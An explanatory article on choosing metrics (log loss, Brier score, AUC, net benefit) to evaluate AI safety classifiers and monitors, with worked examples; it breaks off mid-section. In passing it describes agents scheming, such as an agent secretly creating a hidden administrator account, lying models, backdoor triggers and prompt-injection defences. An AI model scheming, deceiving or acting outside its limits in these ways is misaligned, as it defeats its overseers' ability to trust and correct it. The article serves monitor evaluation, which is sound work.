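# Choosing the scoring rule for AI safety classifiers and monitors: log loss, Brier score, AUC and thresholded metrics

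## What a detector outputs and the four ways of scoring it

Safety classifiers and monitors are programs that take in a prompt, a record of an AI system's behaviour or a whole AI model, and return a number for how suspect it is. Companies that run large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents) use them as an extra defence, because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop every attack. To choose between these detectors, people summarise each one's performance on a set of test items as a single number, called a metric. The usual choices are log loss, the Brier score, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), and metrics that count yes-or-no decisions, such as accuracy. Which detector scores best often depends on the metric, and developers tend to build detectors that score well on the chosen one.

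### What detectors look at

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt filter that checks users' messages to Google's Gemini for requests for help with cyberattacks. The filter is a probe, a small classifier whose inputs are the numbers an LLM computes internally while it processes text. Gemini computes those numbers anyway, so the filter adds very little computation. The task is hard because a student who asks how a famous breach worked writes much the same prompt as an attacker.

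A transcript monitor checks what an AI agent did. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave an LLM the user messages, tool calls and tool outputs from an agent's run. They asked it to rate the run from 1 to 10 for signs of scheming, which is the covert pursuit of goals that the agent's users would not accept. In one test setting, the agent's job was to add cloud storage for a client, and in the scheming runs it also created a hidden administrator account.

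Lie detectors work on single replies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a probe that receives a question and a model's reply, but not the hidden instruction that told the model to deceive or to be truthful. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly.

A backdoor scanner checks an entire model for hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into it and that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise the data used to poison them. It extracts fragments of that data from the model, tests each fragment for the effects that a trigger has on the model's internal attention and on the randomness of its output, and returns a ranked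 list of likely triggers. It needs the model's files, so it cannot scan a model that is only available through a web interface.

All of these produce a suspicion score, but not always on the same scale. The Gemini probe outputs a number between 0 and 1 that can be read as a probability. A 7 from the transcript monitor means only more suspicion than a 6, not a 70% chance of scheming.

### Ten items by hand

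Suppose a prompt filter has scored ten prompts, and experts have labelled four of them as attacks.

| Item | Suspicion score | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | bad |
| B | 0.80 | bad |
| C | 0.70 | harmless |
| D | 0.60 | bad |
| E | 0.40 | harmless |
| F | 0.30 | harmless |
| G | 0.20 | bad |
| H | 0.15 | harmless |
| I | 0.10 | harmless |
| J | 0.05 | harmless |

The base rate is the share of bad items, here 4 out of 10. Test sets often have a far higher base rate than real traffic. For example, Storf and colleagues tested on 7,500 transcripts, half of them bad, though they expected scheming to be rare in practice.

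To act on the scores, an operator picks a threshold and flags everything above it. A threshold of 0.5 flags A, B, C and D. That catches three of the four bad prompts, a detection rate of 75%, and wrongly flags one of the six harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of about 17%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but catches only two bad prompts, A and B. Lowering it to 0.18 catches all four bad prompts but also flags the harmless C, E and F, a false-alarm rate of 50%.

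The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots all of these trade-offs, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical. For the toy set, the detection rate reaches 50% before the first false alarm, 75% after one false alarm, and 100% after three. A detector that cannot tell the two groups apart has a curve along the diagonal.

Operators often choose a false-alarm rate and accept whatever detection rate results. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds at which classifiers guarding Anthropic's Claude models would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Almost all conversations in WildChat and in production are harmless, so both figures are close to false-alarm rates.

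The reliability of both rates depends on how many items were tested. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and raised no alarm on 13 clean ones. The 88% detection rate is reasonably reliable, but the false-alarm rate of zero is much less so, because a scanner that flagged one clean model in five would still raise no alarm on 13 of them about 5% of the time.

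### The formulas

Write $p_i$ for the suspicion score of item $i$, read as a probability that the item is bad, and $y_i$ for the truth, with 1 for bad and 0 for harmless. Log loss over $n$ items is

$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right].$$

Log loss is the average, over all items, of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the detector gave to the item's true label. Item A contributes $-\ln 0.95 = 0.05$. Item G, an attack with a score of only 0.20, contributes $-\ln 0.20 = 1.61$, a third of the total. The ten contributions sum to 4.79, so the log loss is 0.479. Machine-learning papers usually call log loss cross-entropy.

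The Brier score replaces the logarithm with a squared difference:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

Item G now adds $0.8^2 = 0.64$, so the total is 1.62 and the Brier score is 0.162. Lower is better for both metrics. Both are also proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the probability they believe. They differ most on confident errors. If the detector had given G a score of 0, the Brier score would rise to 0.198, while the log loss would be infinite.

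AUC ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. It is the share of all pairs of one bad and one harmless item in which the bad item has the higher score, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i\,\text{bad}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{harmless}}\left[\mathbf{1}(p_i>p_j)+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}(p_i=p_j)\right],$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of bad and harmless items. The toy set has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. A and B each outrank all six harmless items, D outranks five and G three, which makes 20 out of 24, or 0.833. Measuring the area under the ROC curve gives the same answer.

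Thresholded metrics start from four counts. At a threshold of 0.5, the toy set has three hits (TP), one false alarm (FP), one miss (FN) and five harmless items correctly left unflagged (TN).

- Accuracy is $(TP+TN)/n$, which gives 80%.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and one minus the false-alarm rate, which gives 79%.
- F1 is $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, which gives 0.75. It combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged items that are really bad, and leaves out the harmless items that raised no alarm.
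- Detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate lets the alarm side set the threshold. With no false alarms allowed it is 50%, and with one in six allowed it is 75%.

These choices make published results hard to compare. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports the accuracy of its lie-detecting probes, which reached more than 90% on the best models. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.979 for a probe that looks for falsification by AI agents. With the threshold set for false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, that probe caught 56.8% of the bad runs, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. We can't tell from an accuracy figure how the probes in *Caught in the Act* would do under the same limits.

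### Calibration and discrimination

A detector can fail in two separate ways. It can be poorly calibrated, meaning that its scores don't match how often items are bad. For example, far fewer or far more than 70% of the items it scores 0.7 might be bad. It can also discriminate poorly, meaning that its scores don't separate bad items from harmless ones, whether or not the scores are calibrated.

Two extreme detectors, run on the same ten prompts, illustrate these failures separately. A "perfect ranker" gives every bad prompt 0.95 and every harmless prompt 0.90. A "constant detector" gives every prompt 0.40, the base rate.

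| Metric | Toy detector | Perfect ranker | Constant detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.479 | 1.402 | 0.673 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.162 | 0.487 | 0.240 |
| AUC | 0.833 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Accuracy, threshold 0.5 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Balanced accuracy, threshold 0.5 | 79% | 50% | 50% |
| F1, threshold 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Detection rate with no false alarms | 50% | 100% | 0% |

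The constant detector beats the perfect ranker on log loss, Brier score and accuracy at 0.5, although it carries no information about which prompts are attacks. The ranker scores higher on AUC. It is also much easier to repair, because no remapping of the constant detector's single score can separate attacks from harmless prompts. Anyone with a few labelled examples can move the ranker's threshold to 0.92, or remap 0.95 to "almost certainly bad" and 0.90 to "almost certainly harmless".

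Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, give a way to measure both failures inside one score. They recalibrate the detector first: going up the ranking, they pool neighbouring items wherever the observed frequency of bad items would otherwise fall, and replace each score with the frequency in its pool. Any proper score then splits exactly into

$$\text{score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

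Miscalibration is how much recalibration improves the score. Uncertainty is the score of a constant forecast at the base rate, and discrimination is how far the recalibrated detector beats that forecast. For the toy detector's Brier score, the sum is 0.045 − 0.123 + 0.240 = 0.162. For the perfect ranker it is 0.487 − 0.240 + 0.240, so all of its loss is miscalibration. The constant detector has zero miscalibration and zero discrimination.

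Real forecasts show a milder version of the same split. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared several services that predict solar flares a day ahead. A Belgian and an Irish forecast discriminated about equally well (0.053 and 0.052), but the Irish one had higher miscalibration (0.034 against 0.014) and so a worse Brier score (0.193 against 0.172). A Korean forecast was better calibrated than either but discriminated less. Its Brier score of 0.184 put it ahead of the Irish forecast, but its infinite log loss put it last, even though both scoring rules are proper.

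### From metric to detector

A metric can serve as a report on a finished detector or as a target that developers use to choose what to build or submit. NIST, the US standards agency, used metrics in both ways in its leaderboard for TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoored models. The main results table listed each team's submission with the lowest cross-entropy, along with that submission's Brier score and AUC. Cross-entropy was the target, and the other two were reports. A team might have had another submission with a higher AUC, but it would not have appeared in that table.

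A target shapes a detector by four routes. The most direct is the training loss, which the learning algorithm reduces step by step. Log loss works well here because it responds to every small change in a score. AUC changes only when two items swap places in the ranking, and accuracy only when an item crosses the threshold, so neither gives the algorithm a slope to follow. Kramár and colleagues accordingly trained their probes on log loss, even though they judged the finished probes by a weighted sum of error rates. Storf and colleagues targeted partial AUC, which counts only the part of the ROC curve with false-alarm rates below 20%. Partial AUC can be computed only for a whole dataset, but the automatic tools they used to improve the monitor's prompt needed a loss for each transcript. They used classification errors around a cut-off of 5 instead, and the resulting prompts did no better on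 the test transcripts than prompts picked from a simple list. Storf and colleagues mostly blame overfitting, though the mismatch between the loss and the target may have contributed.

Developers can use any metric to choose among finished detectors. Storf and colleagues used partial AUC to choose from 15 prompts on three LLMs. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) used cross-entropy on held-out models to tune a backdoor detector. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest weighted error on validation data. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. Picking the best starting point lowered the error on test data by only 0.008 on average. A typical version of the best design had an error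 of 0.025, compared with 0.064 for the simplest design, so a metric probably has more influence when developers use it to choose between designs than between starting points.

Post-processing changes a detector's outputs after training, usually by setting a threshold. Kramár and colleagues set theirs by the same weighted error. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that TrojAI teams scored on log loss quickly learned to clip their probabilities away from 0 and 1, which limits the loss but doesn't make a detector any better at telling poisoned models from clean ones. Calling a clean model poisoned with probability 1 gives an infinite log loss, while capping the probability at 0.99 limits the loss to 4.6.

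The last route is through how developers use their time. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's early detectors were often right when thresholded at 0.5 but poorly calibrated, and that teams put significant work into calibration to improve their cross-entropy. That work would not have improved their AUC, because stretching or squeezing the scores without changing their order leaves AUC unchanged. Some of this effort is now automated, but its direction still depends on the metric. Kramár and colleagues had AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and tests variants of a program, search for new probe designs using a weighted mix of false alarms and misses as the objective.

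## Write down the decision first: costs, base rates and alarm budgets

A metric must weigh errors roughly as the operator would to steer developers towards the detector the operator needs. Accuracy, for example, counts a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad, which few operators of safety monitors would accept. Before choosing a metric, it helps to write down how much worse a miss is than a false alarm and how rare bad items are. Some operators also have an alarm budget, a limit on how many alarms they can handle.

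### When to flag an item

Let $k$ be the cost ratio, the number of false alarms that one missed bad item is worth. Suppose a calibrated detector gives an item a probability $p$ of being bad. Counted in false alarms, leaving the item alone costs $pk$ on average and flagging it costs $1-p$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{1}{1+k}.$$

An operator who considers the two errors equally bad should flag items whose probability of being harmful is above 50%. One who would accept 19 false alarms to avoid a miss should flag above 5%. For one who would accept 999, the threshold is 0.1%, so most flagged items may well be harmless. The base rate doesn't appear in the formula because a calibrated probability already reflects it. If the detector is poorly calibrated, the operator has to find the threshold from labelled data instead.

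The cost of a miss here means the extra cost compared with catching the item. If every flag leads to a paid review, catching the item also costs a review, so the operator should subtract the cost of that review from the harm of a miss.

*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a defence that filters requests to an LLM's external tools and sends doubtful ones to a second model for review. The system followed the second model's verdict only when it was more cautious than the original decision. Following every verdict would have cut false alarms from 178 to 121 but raised misses from 182 to 215. Choosing between the two designs requires a cost ratio, because avoiding 57 false alarms justifies 33 more misses only if a miss is less than about 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

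However, about 70% of the 5,000 test requests were attacks. If the same error rates held in traffic with one attack per 1,000 requests, the change would remove about 3,900 false alarms for every extra attack it missed. That trade would be good for almost any operator.

The same arithmetic applies to the weights that Kramár and colleagues used for their Gemini probes, 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic and 5 for missed attacks. These weights apply to error rates, so the tenfold difference between them doesn't hold for single prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a percentage point of false alarms covers 999 times as many prompts as a percentage point of misses, so one miss counts as much as about 100 false alarms. If one prompt in 100 is an attack, one miss counts as much as about 10.

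Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it because the detectors missed too many attacks. With the lower weight, one probe design wrongly flagged 0.11% of ordinary short prompts, compared with 0.5% under the final weights. But it missed 17.6% of plainly worded attacks instead of 11.4%, and 70% of attacks disguised as stories instead of 51%. Writing down the weights let the developers see what their first guess implied and correct it.

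### Regret at one cost setting

Operators with different cost ratios are easier to compare if the two costs add up to 1. Let $c$ be the cost of a false alarm and $1-c$ the cost of a miss. Then the cost ratio is $k=(1-c)/c$, and the best threshold for a calibrated detector is $c$. For example, a cost ratio of 99 corresponds to $c=0.01$.

Regret is how much more a detector costs, per item, than a perfect detector would. With $\pi$ for the base rate, and both error rates taken at a threshold of $c$,

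$$R(c) = c\,(1-\pi)\times\text{false-alarm rate} \;+\; (1-c)\,\pi\times\text{miss rate}.$$

In the ten-prompt toy set, a threshold of 0.5 gave one false alarm and one miss, so $R(0.5) = (0.5+0.5)/10 = 0.1$. A threshold of 0.18 gave three false alarms and no misses, so $R(0.18) = 3\times 0.18/10 = 0.054$.

### Proper scores as regret averaged over costs

Operators rarely know $c$ exactly, and a public contest may serve many operators with different costs. One solution is to average regret over all values of $c$ between 0 and 1, with a weight $w(c)$ for how much each value matters. The Brier score and log loss are both averages of this kind.

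To see why, take a harmless item with a suspicion score of $s$. An operator with cost setting $c$ flags it if $s$ is above $c$, and pays $c$ for the false alarm. Adding up over all the settings below $s$ gives a total cost of

$$\int_0^s c\,w(c)\,dc.$$

If the item is bad, the operators whose $c$ is above $s$ miss it, and each pays $1-c$. The total is

$$\int_s^1 (1-c)\,w(c)\,dc.$$

With a constant weight of 2, the integrals come to $s^2$ and $(1-s)^2$, which are the Brier penalties for a harmless and a bad item. With $w(c)=1/(c(1-c))$, they come to $-\ln(1-s)$ and $-\ln s$, the log loss penalties. Averaging over all items gives

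$$\text{Brier} = \int_0^1 2R(c)\,dc, \qquad \text{Log loss} = \int_0^1 \frac{R(c)}{c(1-c)}\,dc.$$

*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) works through the same Brier integral. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) credits Schervish with the more general result that every proper scoring rule is a mixture of cost-weighted errors. As *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) points out, a weight function is therefore enough to identify a proper rule. Choosing between proper rules thus means choosing which costs matter.

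*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) states the Brier identity without the necessary factor of 2, though the proof in its appendix includes it. For example, a detector that scores every item 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, twice its regret of 0.125 averaged evenly over $c$. The omission doesn't affect any ranking.

The two weightings differ most where safety monitors are likely to operate. The Brier score gives $c=0.01$ the same weight as $c=0.5$, so half of its weight goes to operators for whom a false alarm is worse than a miss, and only 1% goes to cost ratios above 99. Log loss has a weight of 4 at $c=0.5$, 101 at $c=0.01$ and about 1,001 at $c=0.001$. It gives values of $k$ from 10 to 100 as much weight as values from 100 to 1,000. It is also symmetric, so it puts a lot of weight on operators who would rather miss a thousand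 attacks than raise one false alarm.

Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting $2R(c)$ against $c$ to get what they call a Murphy curve. The area under it is the Brier score. A detector whose curve lies below another's everywhere scores better under every proper rule and is the better choice whatever the costs. In the solar flare data, a US forecast beat the Korean one in this way. If the curves cross, two proper rules can rank the detectors differently, and somebody has to decide which costs are realistic.

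### Two detectors, 100,000 transcripts

Suppose an operator has 100,000 transcripts to check, of which 100 are bad. Detector A flags 60% of the bad ones and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Detector B flags 95% of the bad ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Each detector gives one score to everything it flags and another to everything else.

To calibrate them, replace each score with the share of bad transcripts among those that received it. A flags 60 bad and about 100 harmless transcripts, so its high score becomes 60/159.9, or 0.375. B flags 95 bad and 9,990 harmless ones, so its high score becomes 95/10,085, or 0.0094.

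| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts flagged | 60 | 95 |
| Harmless transcripts flagged | about 100 | 9,990 |
| Calibrated score if flagged | 0.375 | 0.0094 |
| Calibrated score if not flagged | 0.00040 | 0.000056 |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.925 |
| Brier score, improvement on the base rate | 22% | 0.8% |
| Log loss, improvement on the base rate | 42% | 25% |

The improvements are relative to a forecast of 0.001 for every transcript. Summed over all 100,000 transcripts, the Brier penalty is 99.9 for that base-rate forecast, 77.5 for A and 99.1 for B. The log loss is 790.7 for the base-rate forecast, 458.7 for A and 591.7 for B. With only two scores, AUC is the average of the detection rate and one minus the false-alarm rate. For A, this is (0.60 + 0.999)/2.

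B has the higher AUC, but A does better on both proper scores. The table below gives their costs at four cost ratios, in units of one false alarm.

| Cost ratio $k$ | Flag nothing | Detector A | Detector B | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 10,040 | 99,900 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 4,100 | 10,490 | 99,900 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 40,100 | 14,990 | 99,900 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 400,100 | 59,990 | 99,900 |

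A's cost is $99.9 + 40k$ and B's is $9{,}990 + 5k$. They are equal when $35k = 9{,}890.1$, so A has the lower cost unless a miss is as bad as about 283 false alarms or more. At a ratio of 100, an organiser who chose by AUC would pick B, which is worse than having no detector. At 1,000, an organiser who chose by Brier score or log loss would pick A, which has more than twice the cost of B.

Accuracy does worse still. It is 99.86% for A and 90.0% for B, but flagging nothing gets 99.9%.

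B barely improves the Brier score because all of its scores are low. An operator who knows only the base rate flags nothing unless $c$ is below 0.001. With B, the operator flags some transcripts once $c$ falls below 0.0094, but over the remaining 99% of the range the operator flags nothing with or without B. Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns against treating a model as useless because its Brier score is close to that of the base rate. B is an example, since it finds 95 of the 100 bad transcripts and clears nine-tenths of the harmless ones.

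### Separate decisions and shared quotas

So far, we have treated each flag as a separate decision. Some operators instead have reviewers who can read exactly $K$ transcripts a day, so flagging one means leaving out another. Flores and colleagues (revised 2026) sort metrics by whether such a quota exists and by whether the operator knows the threshold when choosing a detector.

| | Separate decisions | Shared quota of $K$ flags |
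|---|---|---|
| Threshold or quota known | Net benefit; accuracy if both errors cost the same | Precision or recall among the top $K$ |
| Threshold or quota uncertain | Brier score, log loss | AUC, area under the precision-recall curve |

The cost ratio drops out when the quota is fixed. If there are $P$ bad items and a detector puts $TP$ of them among its $K$ flags, it raises $K-TP$ false alarms and misses $P-TP$ bad items. The total cost is

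$$c(K-TP) + (1-c)(P-TP) = cK + (1-c)P - TP.$$

Only $TP$ depends on the detector, so the best detector puts the most bad items in the top $K$, whatever the cost of a miss. When $K$ varies, the table suggests using AUC, though researchers dispute which costs AUC implies when the decisions are separate.

Flores and colleagues argue that most real decisions are made separately and have uncertain thresholds, yet few researchers report the Brier score or log loss. They had an LLM read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and list the metrics used for yes-or-no classifiers. Accuracy appeared in 55.8% of the relevant papers at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and in 61.3% at FAccT, a fairness and accountability conference. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% reported AUC. Proper scoring rules appeared in fewer than 15%.

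The counts are probably about right, as a stronger model gave similar results and the researchers checked a handful of papers by hand. The claim that researchers use the wrong metrics has less support. It depends on what kind of decision each classifier was for, which the summary leaves out because it was harder for an LLM to judge. The stronger model's results did suggest that separate decisions were far more common than quotas.

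### Net benefit and the objection from medicine

An operator who knows the cost ratio doesn't need to average over costs at all. Medical researchers often use net benefit, which is the number of hits minus the number of false alarms divided by $k$, per item:

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{TP - FP/k}{n}.$$

At a cost ratio of 100, A's 100 false alarms cancel out one of its 60 hits, so its net benefit is 59 per 100,000 transcripts. B's false alarms outweigh its 95 hits, and its net benefit is −5. At a cost ratio of 1,000, A's net benefit is about 60 and B's is 85.

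A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, $1/(1+k)$, and usually includes lines for treating everyone and treating no one. According to *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025), a 0.01 increase in net benefit is equivalent to correctly identifying one more patient per 100 with no change in false alarms. The lines for treating everyone and no one are useful for monitors too, since they would show that B is worse than no detector at a cost ratio of 100.

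*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) argues that the Brier score can favour the wrong test when a disease is uncommon but missing it does great harm. In the paper's example, 20% of patients have a dangerous disease that is easy to treat, and missing it is 19 times worse than treating a healthy patient. One test catches 95% of cases but wrongly flags half of the healthy patients. The other catches 50% of cases but wrongly flags 5% of the healthy patients. Because most patients are healthy, the Brier score favours the second test, which raises fewer false alarms.

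Among 100 patients, the sensitive test has one miss and 40 false alarms, for a cost of 59. The other test has ten misses and four false alarms, for a cost of 194. Yet the sensitive test has a much worse Brier score, 0.41 against 0.14, if the results count as probabilities of 0 and 1. Calibrating both tests narrows the gap, but the sensitive test still scores worse, 0.139 against 0.117. Net benefit at a 5% threshold correctly ranks the sensitive test first, with 0.169 against 0.098. Treating every patient has a Brier score of 0.80 but would still be better than using the less sensitive test.

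Flores and colleagues interpret the objection as saying that the Brier score includes costs no doctor would consider plausible. They agree that the full range of costs is too wide, but don't think this is a reason to give up proper scores. They show that net benefit at a given $c$ equals $\pi - R(c)/(1-c)$, so it ranks detectors exactly as regret does at that $c$. The Brier score averages the same regret over the full range of $c$, so the remedy is to average over a narrower range.

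Their version asks for a lowest and a highest plausible cost setting, $a$ and $b$. It raises any score below $a$ to $a$ and lowers any score above $b$ to $b$, which we can write as $\text{clip}(s)$. The bounded Brier score is then

$$\frac{1}{b-a}\left[\overline{(y-\text{clip}(s))^2} - \overline{(y-\text{clip}(y))^2}\right],$$

where the bars are averages over all items. This equals twice the average regret between $a$ and $b$. The subtracted term is the penalty that a perfect detector would get after clipping. A bounded log loss works in the same way, with log loss in place of squared error.

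If the operator of the 100,000-transcript monitor believes a miss is as bad as 300 to 3,000 false alarms, B improves on the base-rate forecast by 75% and A by 57%, measured by the bounded Brier score. Over the full range, B improved by 0.8% and A by 22%, so the bounds reverse the ranking.

Flores and colleagues reran the example from Assel and colleagues with thresholds limited to 5–20%, and the sensitive test also scored better there, at 0.12 against 0.18 (lower is better). They then tested models that predict breast cancer, for which published treatment thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. A model tuned to a 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the others) but the best bounded Brier score.

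The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Assel and colleagues don't object to the Brier score in general, and have used it themselves in the early stages of building models. They also say a version with realistic costs might work well. For a contest that serves several operators, a bounded score seems the better choice, since it gives one number without assuming that they all have the same costs. An operator with a single well-understood cost ratio can use net benefit.

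Bounded scores, however, give developers no incentive to make probabilities above the upper bound accurate. With an upper bound of 0.0033, for example, probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9 earn the same score. This matters if somebody later uses the detector with a different cost ratio. Bounded scores are still proper, because honest probabilities never do worse than others, but dishonest ones sometimes do just as well. All of these methods also require probabilities, so ratings like the transcript monitor's would first need to be calibrated.

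### What an organiser should ask before naming a metric

An organiser should start with what a flag triggers, because that determines how much harm a given false-alarm rate does. In Cunningham and colleagues' work on Claude, a lightweight first classifier sent about 10% of traffic to a more accurate second one, which was acceptable because users didn't notice. A flag from the final stage blocks the conversation, and a refusal rate of only 0.38% had made an earlier system hard to deploy. Detector B could therefore work well as a first stage even if it is unusable as the last.

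Metrics based on flags can miss this difference. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, adding the review model didn't change which of the 5,000 requests counted as flagged, so accuracy and F1 stayed the same. But the system refused 72 harmless requests without asking a human, up from 23. If refusal is worse for users than a delay for review, the organiser should count the two outcomes separately.

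Responding to a flag can cost more than it saves. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluated monitors that raise an alarm when an AI-controlled robot seems about to fail. The monitors beat the reference level in 61 of 75 comparisons on measures of detection and timing. When the cost of intervening was included, none of the 15 combinations of monitor and test setting had a reliably lower cost than never intervening. Five had a lower cost than random alarms at the same rate, but so did a decoy monitor with its signal deliberately reversed. A contest should therefore include "flag nothing" as an entry, since beating random alarms is weak evidence that a monitor is worth using.

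The next step is to find out whom a false alarm affects. *ScopeJudge* (2026) studies LLM judges that check the actions of AI agents doing security testing, before the agents carry them out. A miss lets an agent act outside its limits. A false alarm takes up a human reviewer's time, and too many may lead reviewers to approve requests without reading them properly. The harm from each additional false alarm then depends on how many there already are, which a fixed cost ratio leaves out. *ScopeJudge* recommends two settings for different needs instead of the one with the highest F1. An organiser could ask both the reviewers and the people a miss would harm what range of cost ratios they consider reasonable.

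The organiser also needs to estimate the base rate in real traffic, because a test set with a different base rate can reverse the ranking. If half of the transcripts in the earlier example were bad, B would improve the Brier score by 72% and A by 43%, reversing their earlier order. B would be the better choice whenever a miss was more than 0.28 times as bad as a false alarm. The organiser can give harmless transcripts more weight to imitate real traffic, but the test set must contain many of them. With only 500, each false alarm would represent about 200 in the full 100,000.

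*PreAct-Bench* (2026) shows how much a balanced test set can inflate F1. In this benchmark, LLMs predict from the early steps of a task whether an agent will later act unethically, and half of the 1,000 cases are bad. One very small model had an F1 of 0.667 in all five subject areas, exactly the score it would get by flagging every case. A larger model from the same family averaged 0.510. If only one case in 1,000 were bad, flagging every case would give an F1 of 0.002.

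For the same reason, Hoessly advises against comparing Brier scores from different populations, even if their base rates match. A perfect forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25 if every item has a true risk of 50%, but 0 if half the items are certain to be bad and the other half are certain to be harmless.

Finally, the organiser should ask whether review capacity is fixed, and at what level. Suppose reviewers can read 1,000 of the 100,000 transcripts, and choose at random among those with equal scores. With A, they would read everything it flagged plus 840 others, and find about 60 bad transcripts. With B, they could read only a tenth of the flagged transcripts, and would find about nine bad ones. B becomes the better choice once they can read more than about 6,600 transcripts.

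## Scoring the probabilities: log loss and the Brier score

Log loss and the Brier score both treat a suspicion score as a probability, so they suit an organiser who wants detectors whose scores can be read as probabilities. Both rules are proper, which means that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. They differ in how heavily they penalise departures from that probability, and the difference is largest for confident errors and for rare bad items, both of which safety monitors have to deal with.

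### Why honest probabilities score best

Suppose a developer believes that an item is bad with probability $p$, but the detector states $q$. The expected Brier penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

Only the first term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q=p$. The expected log loss is $-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$, and its slope in $q$ is

$$\frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}.$$

The slope is negative below $p$ and positive above it, so the minimum is again at $q=p$. Even there, the developer expects to pay $H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, the entropy. Stating some other $q$ adds

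$$D(p,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Some plausible penalties fail this test. Slides from the course Introduction to Machine Learning use absolute error, $|y-q|$, as a counterexample. Its expected value, $p+q(1-2p)$, is linear in $q$, so a developer who believes 70% minimizes the expected penalty by stating 100%. Accuracy is a borderline case, which Dimitriadis and colleagues class as proper but not strictly proper. A developer who believes 70% expects the same accuracy whether the detector states 51%, 70% or 99%.

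Published Brier scores come in two versions. Some papers add up the squared errors for both labels, "bad" and "harmless", which doubles the score. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026), for example, gives a range of 0 to 2. A predicted probability of 50% scores 0.5 in that version and 0.25 in the one used here.

### What recalibration can fix

The same algebra shows where the split between miscalibration and discrimination comes from. Group the test items by the score $s$ they received, and let $c$ be the share of bad items in each group. Every group then repeats the case above, with $c$ as the belief and $s$ as the stated probability. Averaging over all items gives

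$$\text{Brier}=\overline{(s-c)^2}+\overline{c(1-c)},\qquad \text{Log loss}=\overline{D(c,s)}+\overline{H(c)}.$$

The first term in each formula is miscalibration. The second is the loss that remains after a developer replaces every $s$ with its $c$. It is small when the detector discriminates well, meaning that most groups are almost entirely bad or almost entirely harmless.

Recalibrating the outputs can therefore remove only the first term. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves this for all proper rules. For example, recalibration could not improve the score of the constant detector in the first section, because that detector was already calibrated.

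Developers have several standard methods for recalibrating scores. Isotonic regression is the pooling procedure from the first section. Temperature scaling divides every score's log-odds, $\ln(s/(1-s))$, by one fitted number, and Platt scaling also adds a constant. All of them need labelled items that the developer did not use for training, or the recalibrated scores will look better calibrated than they are.

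The gain can be small. *Gate AI* (2026) measures a security detector's expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated and observed frequencies when items are binned by confidence. Isotonic regression cut the ECE from 0.0081 to 0.0016 but the Brier score only from 0.0158 to 0.0153. The detector was already close to calibrated, so almost all of its remaining Brier score was in the second term. ECE is also a poor target by itself, since a detector that gives every item the base rate has an ECE of zero.

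### Confident errors

Suppose a detector is right 89% of the time on a test set where half the items are bad, and states the same confidence in every decision.

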